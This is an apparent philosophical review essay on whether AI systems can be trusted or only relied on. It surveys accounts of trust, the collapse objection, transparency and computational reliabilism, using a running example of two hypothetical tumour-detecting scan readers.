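# Notions between reliability and trust for evaluating AI systems

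## Reliance, reliability, trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people take towards one another when they entrust someone with something that matters to them. Moral philosophers wrote little about it until the 1980s. Most who now write about it agree that trusting someone means relying on them and something more, but disagree about what more it involves. The debate has reached artificial intelligence because governments and companies describe the systems they want as trustworthy. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, points out that the European Union's AI Act, which regulates the sale and use of AI systems in the Union, aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and that Google also describes its AI products as trustworthy. Many philosophers object that people can only rely on such systems, since trust requires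 a trusted party with motives or obligations.

An intermediate notion is any standard that is stricter than reliability and looser than the trustworthiness of a person. For example, someone choosing a diagnostic program for a hospital may want to know, beyond its success rate, why it succeeds, what its makers have committed to do, or how it would behave if circumstances changed, without asking whether it cares about patients. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out several such notions: known grounds for a system's reliability, reliance without monitoring, commitment, proper function, normative expectation (holding that something ought to happen, as distinct from predicting that it will), responsiveness to the people who depend on a system, and the aims behind its behaviour. Judging whether one of these is worth adding to an evaluation first requires settled meanings for "reliability"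 and "trustworthiness".

### Reliance and reliability

Of these notions, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) treats reliance as the uncontroversial one and takes its definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. To rely on X to φ is "to act on the supposition that X ...", where X is a person, an artefact or a natural process and φ is something X might do. X need not know that anyone is relying on it, or why. For example, a traveller relies on a clerk to process a ticket before the train leaves, a hungry person relies on a microwave door to open after two minutes, and a sailor relies on the tide to peak at half past eight.

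The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 1994 that a person who relies on something happening need not believe that it will happen, but has to "work around the supposition that it will". A climber who doubts an old rope but has no other still relies on it once it takes the climber's weight. So reliance can be reluctant. *The Problem of Trust* contrasts reliance with trust on this point, since circumstances can force a person to rely on something, whereas trust involves some willingness to rely. Reliance can also go unnoticed. A radiologist who looks only at the scans that a program has flagged relies on the program for all the others, whatever she thinks of it.

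Reliability is a property of the thing on which people rely. Ferrario defines it in the technical sense as a system's capacity to perform its intended function without failure, which engineers typically model as a probability over time. For evaluation, it helps to define reliability more explicitly as how dependably a system performs a stated task under stated conditions. If a program correctly reads 95% of adult chest X-rays from one make of scanner, its reliability for that task under those conditions is 95%. Without further evidence, that figure cannot be assumed to hold for children's X-rays or for other scanners.

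Relying on someone to do something does not imply approving of it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a friend who cannot help gossiping. Other people can rely on this friend to leak a secret. If the friend keeps quiet for once, their prediction has failed, but it would be absurd to complain of a breach of trust.

### Trust and trustworthiness

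Trust and trustworthiness differ in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude towards people whom we hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness as a property of those people. Trust is usually limited to particular tasks. For example, a patient can trust a doctor to prescribe medicine without having a view on whether the doctor could mend a car. According to the encyclopedia, a person who trusts must accept some vulnerability and rely on the other party to be both competent at the task and willing to do it. The idea of competence applies easily to machines, but nearly all the dispute is about willingness and whether its source matters.

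Trust, an attitude, and trustworthiness, a property, often occur without each other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives an example of each case. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients very probably trusted her because they did not know this. In the opposite case, prejudice about a speaker's sex, race or class leads a listener to withhold trust from someone who deserves it.

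It is easy to confuse a system's properties with people's attitudes towards it when discussing AI. Durán and Pozzi themselves define reliance in one place as a property that helps to make a party trustworthy, and in another as an attitude of humans towards AI systems. The inconsistency matters because properties and attitudes require different evidence. If nurses report great trust in a program on a questionnaire, their answers are evidence about the nurses. A friendlier interface might raise their reported trust without changing the program's outputs. An evaluation of the system has to examine its properties, and users' attitudes are relevant only when assessing whether they fit those properties.

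### Why trust seems to exceed reliance

The standard argument that trust is more than reliance starts from what people feel when things go wrong. Donati quotes Katherine Hawley's 2014 version. If you trust a friend to look after a precious glass vase and the friend carelessly breaks it, you may feel betrayed and angry, and demand an apology. If you put the vase on a shelf and the shelf collapses, you will be disappointed, perhaps upset, but it would be out of place to feel betrayed by the shelf or ask it to apologise.

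The vase is broken in both cases, so the size of the loss cannot explain why we feel disappointed by the shelf but betrayed by the friend. We are disappointed when a prediction turns out false, and the sensible response is to revise the prediction and buy a stronger shelf. Betrayal includes a complaint against the friend, who, unlike the shelf, was answerable for the vase and ought to have acted otherwise.

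People can also rely on one another as they rely on shelves, without trusting them. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 paper that much of the later discussion builds on, recalls Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. Baier also writes that we "can still rely where we no longer trust", and gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy their food there. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep the guards in place.

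The test of betrayal has exceptions even among people. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting the teenager to misuse it, hoping that being treated as responsible will make the teenager responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that when it fails, the person who trusted is more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed. Accidents are another exception, which is why the friend in Hawley's example has to be careless. If the friend had dropped the vase during an earthquake, it would be wrong to feel betrayed even though the trust was real.

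*You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* (Tallant) challenges the prevailing view more directly, arguing that people really do trust inanimate objects, for instance a ladder to hold their weight. Tallant may well be right about the attitudes people have, since many people get angry at objects such as printers. Hawley claims that such feelings are inappropriate, and the title of Tallant's paper suggests a similar view. For evaluation, whether these attitudes are appropriate matters more than whether people have them, because users' feelings of betrayal do not show that a system owed them anything.

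There is also some doubt about whether trust is a kind of reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* observes that people can rely on something because doing so is worthwhile, but cannot come to trust someone merely because trusting would be worthwhile. A hospital's managers can decide to rely on a program because of its cost, but that decision could not make the radiologists trust it. The paper therefore treats reliance as action and trust as a kind of belief that can be the ground for relying. On this view, the familiar definition of trust as reliance plus an extra factor is mistaken, though something still has to distinguish trust from an ordinary forecast.

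### Proposals for the extra factor

Baier proposes that to trust someone is to rely on their good will towards you, rather than on their habits, their fear, or motives that have nothing to do with you. This makes you vulnerable to the limits of that good will, so Baier describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The proposal explains the vase example, since a shelf has neither good nor ill will. It also explains why the shop's customers can go on relying on fear and profit after their trust has gone.

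Holton's counterexample is the confidence trickster. A swindler might tell a kind stranger a story about a sick child and a lost wallet. The scheme works only as long as the stranger stays kind, so the swindler relies on the stranger's goodwill and is vulnerable to its limits, but does not trust the stranger. Baier had already distinguished trust from the ways in which blackmailers and advertisers depend on other people's reactions. The trickster's reliance is harder to distinguish from trust, because the reaction the trickster depends on is goodwill.

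The philosopher Cogley raises the same problem using the example of Bernard Madoff, the financier who ran a vast investment fraud. Cogley proposes that a person who trusts believes the other party owes them goodwill, which Madoff did not believe about his victims. If Cogley is right, part of what turns reliance into trust is a belief held by the person who trusts, which could not be found by inspecting the trusted party.

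Goodwill theories of trust face other objections too. People trust strangers to give them directions without presuming any particular warmth. Someone can also have goodwill without being trustworthy, like Baier's example of a babysitter who, with the best intentions, decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. Goodwill could be defined more broadly to include conscientiousness and decency in general, but Karen Jones, who once held a goodwill theory, came to think that this makes the word a catchall for any positive motive. She now looks instead at whether a person treats another's dependence as a reason to act.

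In Russell Hardin's account, trust does not require affection. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), reproduced by the online collection of definitions InterPARES Trust, Hardin says that I trust you because I believe you have your own reason to look after my interests, which is that you want our relationship to last. Hardin says that you then "encapsulate" my interests in yours. For example, a plumber who wants to be called back next year has a reason to do the job properly this year, and a customer who sees this can trust the plumber on that basis.

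The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on the staff well and has a lasting interest in keeping them, but only so that he can keep fantasising about them. The employer adopts enough of their interests to maintain the relationship but ignores their interest in not being objects of fantasy. By Hardin's standard this employer seems trustworthy, but the women would disagree if they knew his motive. The encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described reliability, not trustworthiness. That seems fair for trust between people. The objection is less damaging when looking for something short of trust, because a stable reason to serve the other party's interests is worth knowing about even if it is not admirable.

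Holton thinks that what trust adds to reliance is an attitude in the person who trusts. To trust is to rely on someone from what he calls the participant stance, which means treating them as a person responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. This account fits the reactions to the vase almost by construction, and critics object to it for that reason, since it includes the readiness to feel betrayed without explaining what would justify the feeling. Hawley offers a counterexample in which my partner relies on me to cook every evening and treats me throughout as a responsible adult, yet knows that I do not want dinner to become a matter of trust between us. If I stop cooking, I have betrayed nobody. Hawley thinks trust also requires a belief that the other party has a commitment to do the thing. Cogley argues that the participant stance does not deal with the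 trickster case either. This seems plausible, since a swindler can regard the victim as a responsible person.

Ferrario judges that each account in this family works in some central cases but faces counterexamples elsewhere. It would therefore be unwise to delay evaluating AI systems until philosophers agree on the extra factor.

### Two scan readers

Two hypothetical diagnostic systems, A and B, each report whether a scan shows a tumour. A hospital tests both on the same 1,000 scans, for which its doctors already have the right answers, and each system is correct on 950.

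A score of 950 in 1,000 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 93.5 to 96.2 per cent for true accuracy, so A and B could differ slightly in accuracy despite having the same score. Suppose, though, that they really are right equally often on scans like these and make the same kinds of errors. Without the second assumption, A's errors might all be missed tumours and B's all false alarms. That would matter a great deal to the doctors, but it would still be a difference in reliability, which they could express by stating two error rates instead of one.

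Other differences between A and B could matter to the hospital. Its staff might understand why A succeeds but have only the score to go on for B. A's maker might have committed to keeping the system to some standard, while B's maker made no commitment. A's training might have favoured finding tumours, while B's favoured finding something that merely correlated with tumours in the test scans. A sceptic will suspect that these differences matter only as evidence of how the systems will do on next year's patients, in which case the real concern is reliability. A useful notion between reliability and trust has to withstand that suspicion and meet three conditions.

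The new notion must be able to distinguish between equally reliable systems. If equal accuracy guaranteed that A and B scored the same on it, the hospital could skip the extra work and use the accuracy figure.

A system without goodwill must be able to meet the standard. Otherwise, the evaluators would first have to settle whether a program has attitudes towards patients. If it doesn't, A and B would both fail, and the hospital still wouldn't know which to buy.

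Some evidence, such as a test, document or record of past use, must also be able to make it more or less likely that A has the property. Otherwise, any vendor could claim the property for any product, and nobody could show that the claim was wrong.

Goodwill fails as an intermediate notion because AI systems have none. Encapsulated interest requires a party that values continuing a relationship, and the descriptions of A and B include no such party. However, the company that sells A may value the hospital's business, so Hardin's account could help the hospital choose between suppliers, using their contracts and their record with other customers as evidence. The participant stance is the worst at separating the two systems because it is a stance users take, and a radiologist could take it towards A but not B even if their code were identical.

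## Whether anything lies between reliance and trust

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) make similar arguments that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Ryan and Hatherley both object to the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that a European Commission expert group published in 2019, and both prefer the term "reliable AI". If reliance is the only attitude that makes sense towards the two scan readers, a hospital choosing between them may seem to have only their dependability to examine.

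### Why Ryan and Hatherley allow only reliance

Leaving aside differences of detail, their argument runs as follows:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also either to count on their goodwill or to hold them to an obligation.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and cannot bear obligations.
3. Some theorists define trust more thinly, as a rational prediction that the other party will perform. AI systems can satisfy that definition, but it describes reliance.
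4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Hatherley illustrates the first premise with a burglar who relies on a homeowner to go out at nine every Monday and a patient who trusts his doctor of 15 years.

Ryan breaks trust into five components: confidence in the other party, belief in their competence, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motive. AI systems can meet the first three. A passenger may be confident in a self-driving car, the car may drive well, and the passenger is vulnerable to what it does. To discuss betrayal, Ryan uses a story from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines that his car's robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light when his wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's program left it no alternative. That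 reason fits a robot with hand-written rules better than one whose behaviour comes from training and may surprise its makers, although being able to surprise people doesn't make a robot answerable to them.

Hatherley and Ryan give different reasons for denying that AI systems have goodwill. Hatherley says that they have no motivation. Ryan allows that engineers might program motivational states into a system, but argues that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Hatherley's claim is easier to dispute, since a system trained to pursue a goal has at least something like an aim. Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, considering general AI still speculative. The language models now in wide use are not narrow in that sense, but Ryan's argument would still apply to them if they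 feel nothing, because it depends on whether a system feels and not on its range of tasks.

Hatherley illustrates the point about obligations with a diagnostic system that misses a disease, leading to the patient's death. People would look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising doctor and the hospital, and blaming the program would be misguided. A doctor takes on a responsibility when a patient trusts them, but when a patient trusts a program, the responsibilities fall on those people and the hospital.

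Ryan draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill to show that the thin definition describes only reliance. Competent people with the same evidence should reach the same judgement about how reliable something is, but they need not agree on whom to trust. People also sign amnesties and peace treaties with parties who have broken their word before, so trust can go beyond what the record supports. These examples show that trusting and forecasting are different attitudes, but we learn little from them about what makes a system worth relying on.

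The European guidelines call for trust in the technology, in the people and organisations behind it, and in the wider social arrangements around it. Ryan objects only to trust in the technology. A further, practical reason is that calling a system trustworthy treats it as a party that can answer for its failures, which takes responsibility away from those who make and use it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies answer for the harm their products cause, and that it would be absurd for a car maker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. Ryan gives the example of the auction site eBay, where users rely on the website and its recommendation algorithms, and trust the company.

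Ryan is right that companies should answer for their products, but gives no measurements to show that calling AI systems "trustworthy" makes companies less likely to do so. Calling them "reliable" doesn't prevent companies from evading responsibility either. A company whose scan reader missed a tumour could argue that the system was 95 per cent reliable, as advertised, and that some errors were therefore to be expected.

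The conclusion that people can only rely on AI, rather than trust it, also does not imply that only reliability matters. People rely on things for good reasons and bad. A climber who uses a rope found at the foot of a cliff relies on it as much as on one that an inspector has tested, so calling both "only reliance" does not settle what a careful climber should ask about a rope.

### The dilemma and the collapse objection

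Lists of criteria for trustworthy AI usually include fairness, accountability and transparency. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock object that those who write these lists do not explain why meeting the criteria makes a system worthy of trust. A criterion is a test for trustworthiness, as a thermometer reading is a test for fever, not an account of what trustworthiness is. They find that the accounts others have offered face a dilemma. Some reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, which makes talk of trustworthy AI nonsense. Others include AI systems, but only by reducing trustworthiness to reliability. Their own solution, modelled on trust in institutions, relies on responsiveness to morally important facts.

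*Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) poses a related dilemma, in which the goal of trustworthy AI is either incoherent or irresponsible. It is incoherent if trust requires social capacities that AI systems lack. The charge of irresponsibility relies on a theory by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, which Ryan's survey leaves out. Nguyen holds that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber stops thinking about the rope. People can take that attitude toward AI systems, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that those who decide how to deploy or regulate AI have no right to ignore what it does.

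Both scan readers would fail any standard that only a full moral agent could meet. The other half of the dilemma is the collapse objection, the charge that any standard a program could meet is only reliability at a more fully described task.

Two systems with the same test score can perform very differently on next year's patients, so the objection is easy to answer if it equates reliability with a test score. A more careful critic lets the hospital gather any evidence about training, design or the maker's record, and then asks what the evidence is for.

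Any property that A has and B lacks may affect what the systems will do in some situation the hospital cares about. If it does, the hospital can include that situation in its description of the task, and A and B will then differ in reliability. If it does not, no patient will ever be better off for it, and the hospital has no reason to pay for it.

Suppose A detects tumours, while B detects something that accompanies tumours in images from the hospital's current scanner. Both are correct on 95 per cent of those images. Next year 30 per cent of the scans will come from a new machine, on which A would be correct 94 per cent of the time and B only 80 per cent. Over the whole year, A would be correct on 94.7 per cent of scans (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 94) and B on 90.5 per cent (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80). The apparent difference in kind is now a difference of 4.2 percentage points in reliability. The critic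 can treat many other virtues in the same way. Fairness becomes accuracy for each group of patients, and robustness becomes accuracy on blurred or noisy images.

This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the hospital can write the fuller description in time, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs give a reason to doubt. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that the system's verdict is necessarily better justified because it makes fewer errors, since a count of errors leaves out what the errors are like.

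In their best-known example, from 2014, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. They also use a thought experiment by Paul Humphreys about a man called Roger, who sorts photographs of cubes from photographs of other things almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube something like a hippopotamus. One such mistake hardly changes Roger's error rate, but it makes people wonder whether he ever knew what a cube was.

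The critic can reply that the hospital should add "and makes no absurd errors" to the task, or give more weight to the errors that do most harm. This works for errors someone has thought of, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that strange errors create risks nobody could have been expected to anticipate. The collapse objection therefore succeeds for an observer who already knows every situation the system will meet and how it will behave. A hospital that has to sign a contract this month knows neither. It may care why A succeeds only because of how A will perform later, but no figure it can obtain now would replace knowing why A succeeds.

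The other half of the critic's argument, that a property with no effect on the system's behaviour is worthless, is also questionable. Suppose that A's maker has promised to compensate patients harmed by its errors, B's maker has not, and the two systems err equally often. A patient harmed by A has a claim that a patient harmed by B lacks. The critic may count the maker's payments as another kind of performance to measure, but the claim exists before anyone pays and even if the maker defaults, so measuring how often the maker pays does not establish whether it owes anything. Collapse is therefore a greater threat to standards for how a system behaves than to standards for what people owe one another because of it.

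### Attempts to keep a moral dimension

Donati thinks that both sides in the dispute about trusting AI leave out morality. Philosophers who allow only reliance treat an AI system like a shelf. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp ground trustworthiness in the obligations that come with a system's function. Donati thinks this definition is so broad that it covers relationships with no moral side. Donati suggests that trust comes in degrees, with AI systems somewhere between people and inanimate objects.

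The main example is a driverless car that swerves and hits one pedestrian instead of another. Donati contrasts it with a collapsing bookshelf and a faulty thermostat, which do little damage. But the size of the harm cannot be what separates them, since a lift can kill people when its cable snaps. Donati considers a similar objection, that a landmine is an ordinary object with terrible effects, and replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, assesses the situation and decides whether to attack. This is the better argument, because the car and the weapon differ from the other objects in selecting between outcomes that matter morally.

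A critic who raises the collapse objection could still define the car's task as driving safely and choosing rightly when a collision is unavoidable, and then measure how often it succeeds. But someone must first decide which choices are right, and measuring the car's performance cannot settle that. So even if the resulting standard is one of reliability, setting it requires answering a moral question. Donati's middle position is unfinished as a standard in its own right. Donati concedes that it is hard to define precisely, and names no property an evaluator could use to tell scan reader A from scan reader B.

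*Hybrid Trust*, a conference abstract, is more definite about the third attitude. It starts from Jonathan Tallant's definition, on which one party trusts another to do something if they believe that the other ought to do it and would do it if called upon. The "ought" can be moral, practical or predictive, so trust need not involve a moral obligation. *Hybrid Trust* then argues that AI systems have moral obligations in a sense, because engineers are working to build moral values into them, and that people can therefore have a hybrid of moral and non-moral trust in them.

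Both steps have problems. On the predictive reading, "the train ought to be here by now" is a forecast, and trust of that kind is hard to distinguish from reliance. As for the moral reading, building a value into a machine does not give the machine a duty. A speed limiter keeps a lorry within the law, but the legal duty belongs to the driver and the haulage company.

Donati has more sympathy for a 2023 proposal by Giacomo Zanotti and two co-authors, who treat trust between people and trust in AI as distinct notions with a common core. In both, as Donati quotes them, reliability is the basis but is not enough, and trust gives people who are vulnerable some assurance beyond a record of performance. This assurance comes from such things as goodwill and moral obligation when the trust is between people, and from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy when it is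 in AI. On this view, machines can lack goodwill and still be trusted, because goodwill is part only of trust between people.

This proposal gives the hospital something to look for. Two equally accurate scan readers can differ in transparency, a program without feelings can be transparent, and documents and tests can show whether it is. Transparency is also harder to reduce to reliability than fairness is. A radiologist who cannot see why a system reached its answer has less chance to disagree with it on good grounds, even when the answer is correct. But the proposal lacks the explanation Purves and colleagues ask for, of why these features amount to trustworthiness rather than just a list of good qualities. The hospital could ask for a reliable, fair and transparent system without using the word "trust".

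Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, also extend trust to artefacts by analogy. They note that in law an instrument cannot possess trust, and treat trustworthiness as a property of a network of relations in which people still play a fundamental part. Ryan, who does not object to trust in the people and organisations around a system, could accept much of this. If Caltagirone and colleagues are right, a hospital cannot assess A from its code and test results alone, and the same program might deserve trust in one hospital but not in another where nobody checks its output.

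### Choosing a concept of trust

Some philosophers have stopped asking what trust really is and ask instead which concept of trust it would be best to have. This approach is called conceptual engineering. It makes it possible to compare agential accounts, which limit trust to parties with capacities such as motives and commitments, with non-agential accounts like Nguyen's, which also allow trust in ropes and programs. Four desiderata serve as the test:

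- **The difference from reliance.** An agential account marks off parties who can respond to being counted on. A non-agential account marks the point at which people stop checking. It has the awkward result that Kant's neighbours trusted him once they set their clocks by him without thinking, but knowing when to stop checking is useful too.
- **Explanatory power.** A good account shows how trusting can be rational and how it helps people to cooperate. Agential accounts can appeal to the wish to live up to what others expect. Non-agential accounts can appeal to the attention that people save when they no longer monitor everything they depend on, tools included.
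- **Emotional responses.** Betrayal seems to favour agential accounts. Defenders of the alternative reply that small breaches of trust between people rarely feel like betrayal, and that a violinist whose bow fails in mid-concert feels more than disappointment. On their view, what these cases share is the shock of a sudden reversal.
- **Distrust.** Distrusting someone is more than not trusting them. On an agential account such as Katherine Hawley's, it involves expecting them not to meet a commitment. On a non-agential account, it is a settled tendency to keep checking.

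The comparison has no clear winner, as long as everyone knows which concept they are using. That seems too generous to non-agential accounts when it comes to the emotions, because shock at a broken bow, unlike betrayal, involves no complaint. A draw seems fair on the other three desiderata.

People may mix the two concepts, calling a program trustworthy in the thin sense and then treating it as though it had obligations. Ryan fears this, and Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, opposes applying the concept of trust to AI because of the function trust serves between people. The conceptual engineer replies that if people cannot properly trust AI, they cannot properly distrust it either, and that the language of distrust may be worth keeping when large companies push opaque products on the public. Whether that benefit outweighs the confusion depends on how people react, so the verdict is only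 a tentative preference for accounts that allow trust in machines but keep the idea that a machine ought to perform in certain ways.

The four desiderata concern what a concept of trust does for the people who use it. None requires the concept to distinguish good scan readers from bad ones, so the hospital could not have learned what to test even from a decisive result.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

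Recent work has not brought agreement. Tacca (2025), in *Can AI systems be trusted?*, calls the choice between trust and mere reliance a central open problem. In Tacca's assessment, accounts that require agency protect the ethical side of trust but misdescribe how people deal with AI. The alternatives fit everyday speech and current policy better, though critics say they lose the ethical side. Ferrario sees no end to the dispute and points out that extending the idea of trust from human relationships to AI is a choice that people must justify. Systematic reviews that Ferrario cites found that experiments on trust in AI had not produced consistent evidence either.

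*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, traces the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four different worldviews. It describes trust as a "boundary object", a term that groups share but interpret differently. In a psychology review, Everett, Claessens and colleagues report something similar in individuals, whose trust in AI concerns both morality and performance. The public therefore does not keep to the distinction that Ryan and Hatherley draw between reliance and trust.

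A disagreement about trust can conceal a different one, as a recent exchange between philosophers shows. Baron argues that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have sound inductive evidence that it works. Fan replies that the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, holds that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If all three replaced "trust" with "rely on", they would still have to decide whether a good record is enough to justify relying on a system when nobody knows how it works. The hospital faces the same question about B.

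Several premises in the wider dispute no longer matter after that substitution. Whether trust requires goodwill and whether a confident prediction counts as trust are questions about the word "trust", and the hospital could run the same tests on A and B whatever the answers. Whether an AI system can feel anything is a question of fact, but it affects the choice of scan reader only if the hospital insists on a standard that requires feeling.

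Other premises do affect what to assess. If a program cannot take the blame for a missed tumour, the hospital needs to find out who will, and to examine that party as well as the program. Researchers could test Ryan's claim that talk of trust shifts responsibility by giving the same product different labels and asking people whom they blame when it fails.

The collapse objection belongs partly in each group. Anyone can describe all good behaviour as reliability at some task, and that is a choice of words. But the hospital must still decide which task to specify, for which patients and scanners, and how much it needs to know about situations its 1,000 test scans do not cover. Two evaluators could disagree about all of these decisions without ever mentioning trust.

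## Reliability with known grounds and stated uncertainty

A hospital that has tested scan reader B on 1,000 scans may know only that B was right on 950 of them. The hospital would also benefit from a good reason to expect B to keep being right on new scans, and from B flagging the scans on which its answer is more likely to be wrong. Neither addition raises questions about goodwill or obligations. Both add only a little to a success rate, and some of the philosophers who recommend them think nothing more is needed.

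### What a success rate leaves out

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman compared a reliable source of beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, if it is still in the kitchen. A bad machine that made a cup that tastes the same by luck is less likely to make another good one. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) bases its account of when people may believe a computer's results on this comparison. A thousand good cups would make luck very unlikely, but if the machine made them all with the same beans and water, we would still not know how it does with others.

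In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that trust requires more than a high probability of success. An outcome is safe, in Pritchard's sense, if it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone watching television in a penthouse is safe from a fatal fall, but someone dangling from its balcony is not, even if both survive. Similarly, Pritchard argues that a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time is reliable in a purely probabilistic sense, but should not be trusted if a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump.

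Suppose a parachute's cord held 9,999 times in 10,000 but was always close to snapping. A skydiver would still prefer a parachute with the same record and a sound cord, presumably because a heavier jumper or a colder day might break the weak one. This fits the collapse objection, since the skydiver wants reliability across a wider range of jumpers and temperatures, but the skydiver can learn about the cord by inspecting it before anyone has jumped in the cold. Pritchard's test relies on the vague word "easily", so an evaluator who adopts it has to decide which small changes count.

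### Looking inside the system

The most direct way to find out why B succeeds is to examine how it works. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys doubted that people could do this for many computer processes. He defines a process as epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether its results are justified. Durán and Formanek distinguish two reasons for this. People may lack access to the steps because the computer generates and discards them too fast, or they may have access but not enough time to check every step. A programmer who knows the processor's circuits can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no human could do the same for a large simulation. Humphreys calls processes like the simulation essentially opaque.

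Julian Newman objected that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, since well-designed software is built from modules that people can understand and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because a module is useful partly for hiding details from the people who work with it. Newman's objection is weaker still against a deep neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. Engineers write the code that trains the network, but training sets the millions of numbers that determine its answers. An engineer can inspect all of those numbers and still not understand how they work together.

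A system can be transparent in some respects and not in others. Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing what happened on a particular run with particular hardware and data. Many methods aim only to explain single results. Datta, Sen and Zick, for example, devised one that measures how much each input to a program influences its output. Durán and Pozzi describe its use on the case of Mr X, a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with an eleventh-grade education, who had never married and had made $14,000 in capital gains. A program classed him as low-income. This was odd, since only 2.1 per cent of people with capital gains above $10,000 fall into that class, and one might suspect that his origins had counted against him. According to the method's report, the main influences were his marital status, his relationships and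 his education.

Durán and Pozzi take a report like this to support the belief that the result has scientific value. It seems only to partly ease one suspicion about the program. Mr X may well still have a high income, and learning that the program relied on his being unmarried should not make anyone more confident that it got his income right.

Durán and Pozzi raise a similar objection themselves, using a neural network that sorts photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. Someone could establish exactly which features it measures without learning anything about why people commit crimes. But the example also shows that transparency is better at exposing bad grounds than at establishing good ones. If someone discovered that the network used the curve of the mouth, they would have an excellent reason not to rely on it, however accurate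 it was. Similarly, an image of the areas that most influenced B's answer would be strong evidence against B if it highlighted a label in the corner of the scan, but only weak evidence in its favour if it highlighted the tumour.

Durán and Pozzi also note that many explanations of a program come from a second, simpler program that represents it. The simpler program may leave out something important, or its maker may have designed it to make the original look good. Checking it with a third program only raises the same doubt about the third, a problem Durán and Pozzi call the transparency regress. An experiment on the original program's outputs may stop the regress more easily than they suggest. Suppose that LIME, a tool that produces such explanations, cites a patient's sneezing as the reason for a diagnosis of flu. Someone can delete the sneezing from the record, run the diagnostic program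 again and see whether the answer changes, without opening the program.

### Judging the system from outside

Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, a view about computer simulations that adapts Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On their view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers don't have to follow the simulation's steps, and the evidence for its reliability can come entirely from outside it.

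Goldman's original theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable. If Peter believes a piece of algebra because he read it in a textbook, the belief is justified as long as the textbook is in fact a good source. The hospital cannot use that version, since it does not know whether B is a good source. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who uses a checking procedure to show that a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking that the procedure is reliable too. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts by placing households at random. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, nobody should believe the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. Each check depends on others, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Their account therefore faces a regress,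 as transparency does, although some of their chains at least reach a comparison with the world.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. The strongest is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly solves the intended equations and comparing its results with measurements. Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one model. Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and their contacts, the other whole populations in the cells of a grid. The two converged on key variables as well as on results. The remaining sources are a method's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

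Durán and Pozzi sort the evidence for an AI system's reliability into three kinds of indicator. Technical performance covers the system's design and code, the handling of its data, and tests of its accuracy. Computer-based scientific practice concerns how theories and established findings get into the system, for instance through the journals from which developers select a medical program's training material. The third kind, the social construction of scientific beliefs, is the scrutiny that other people give a system's results before accepting them. For example, when a system built by BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients. The team using the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. The exchange gave doctors better grounds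 for acting on the suggestion without anyone having to explain how the system had arrived at it.

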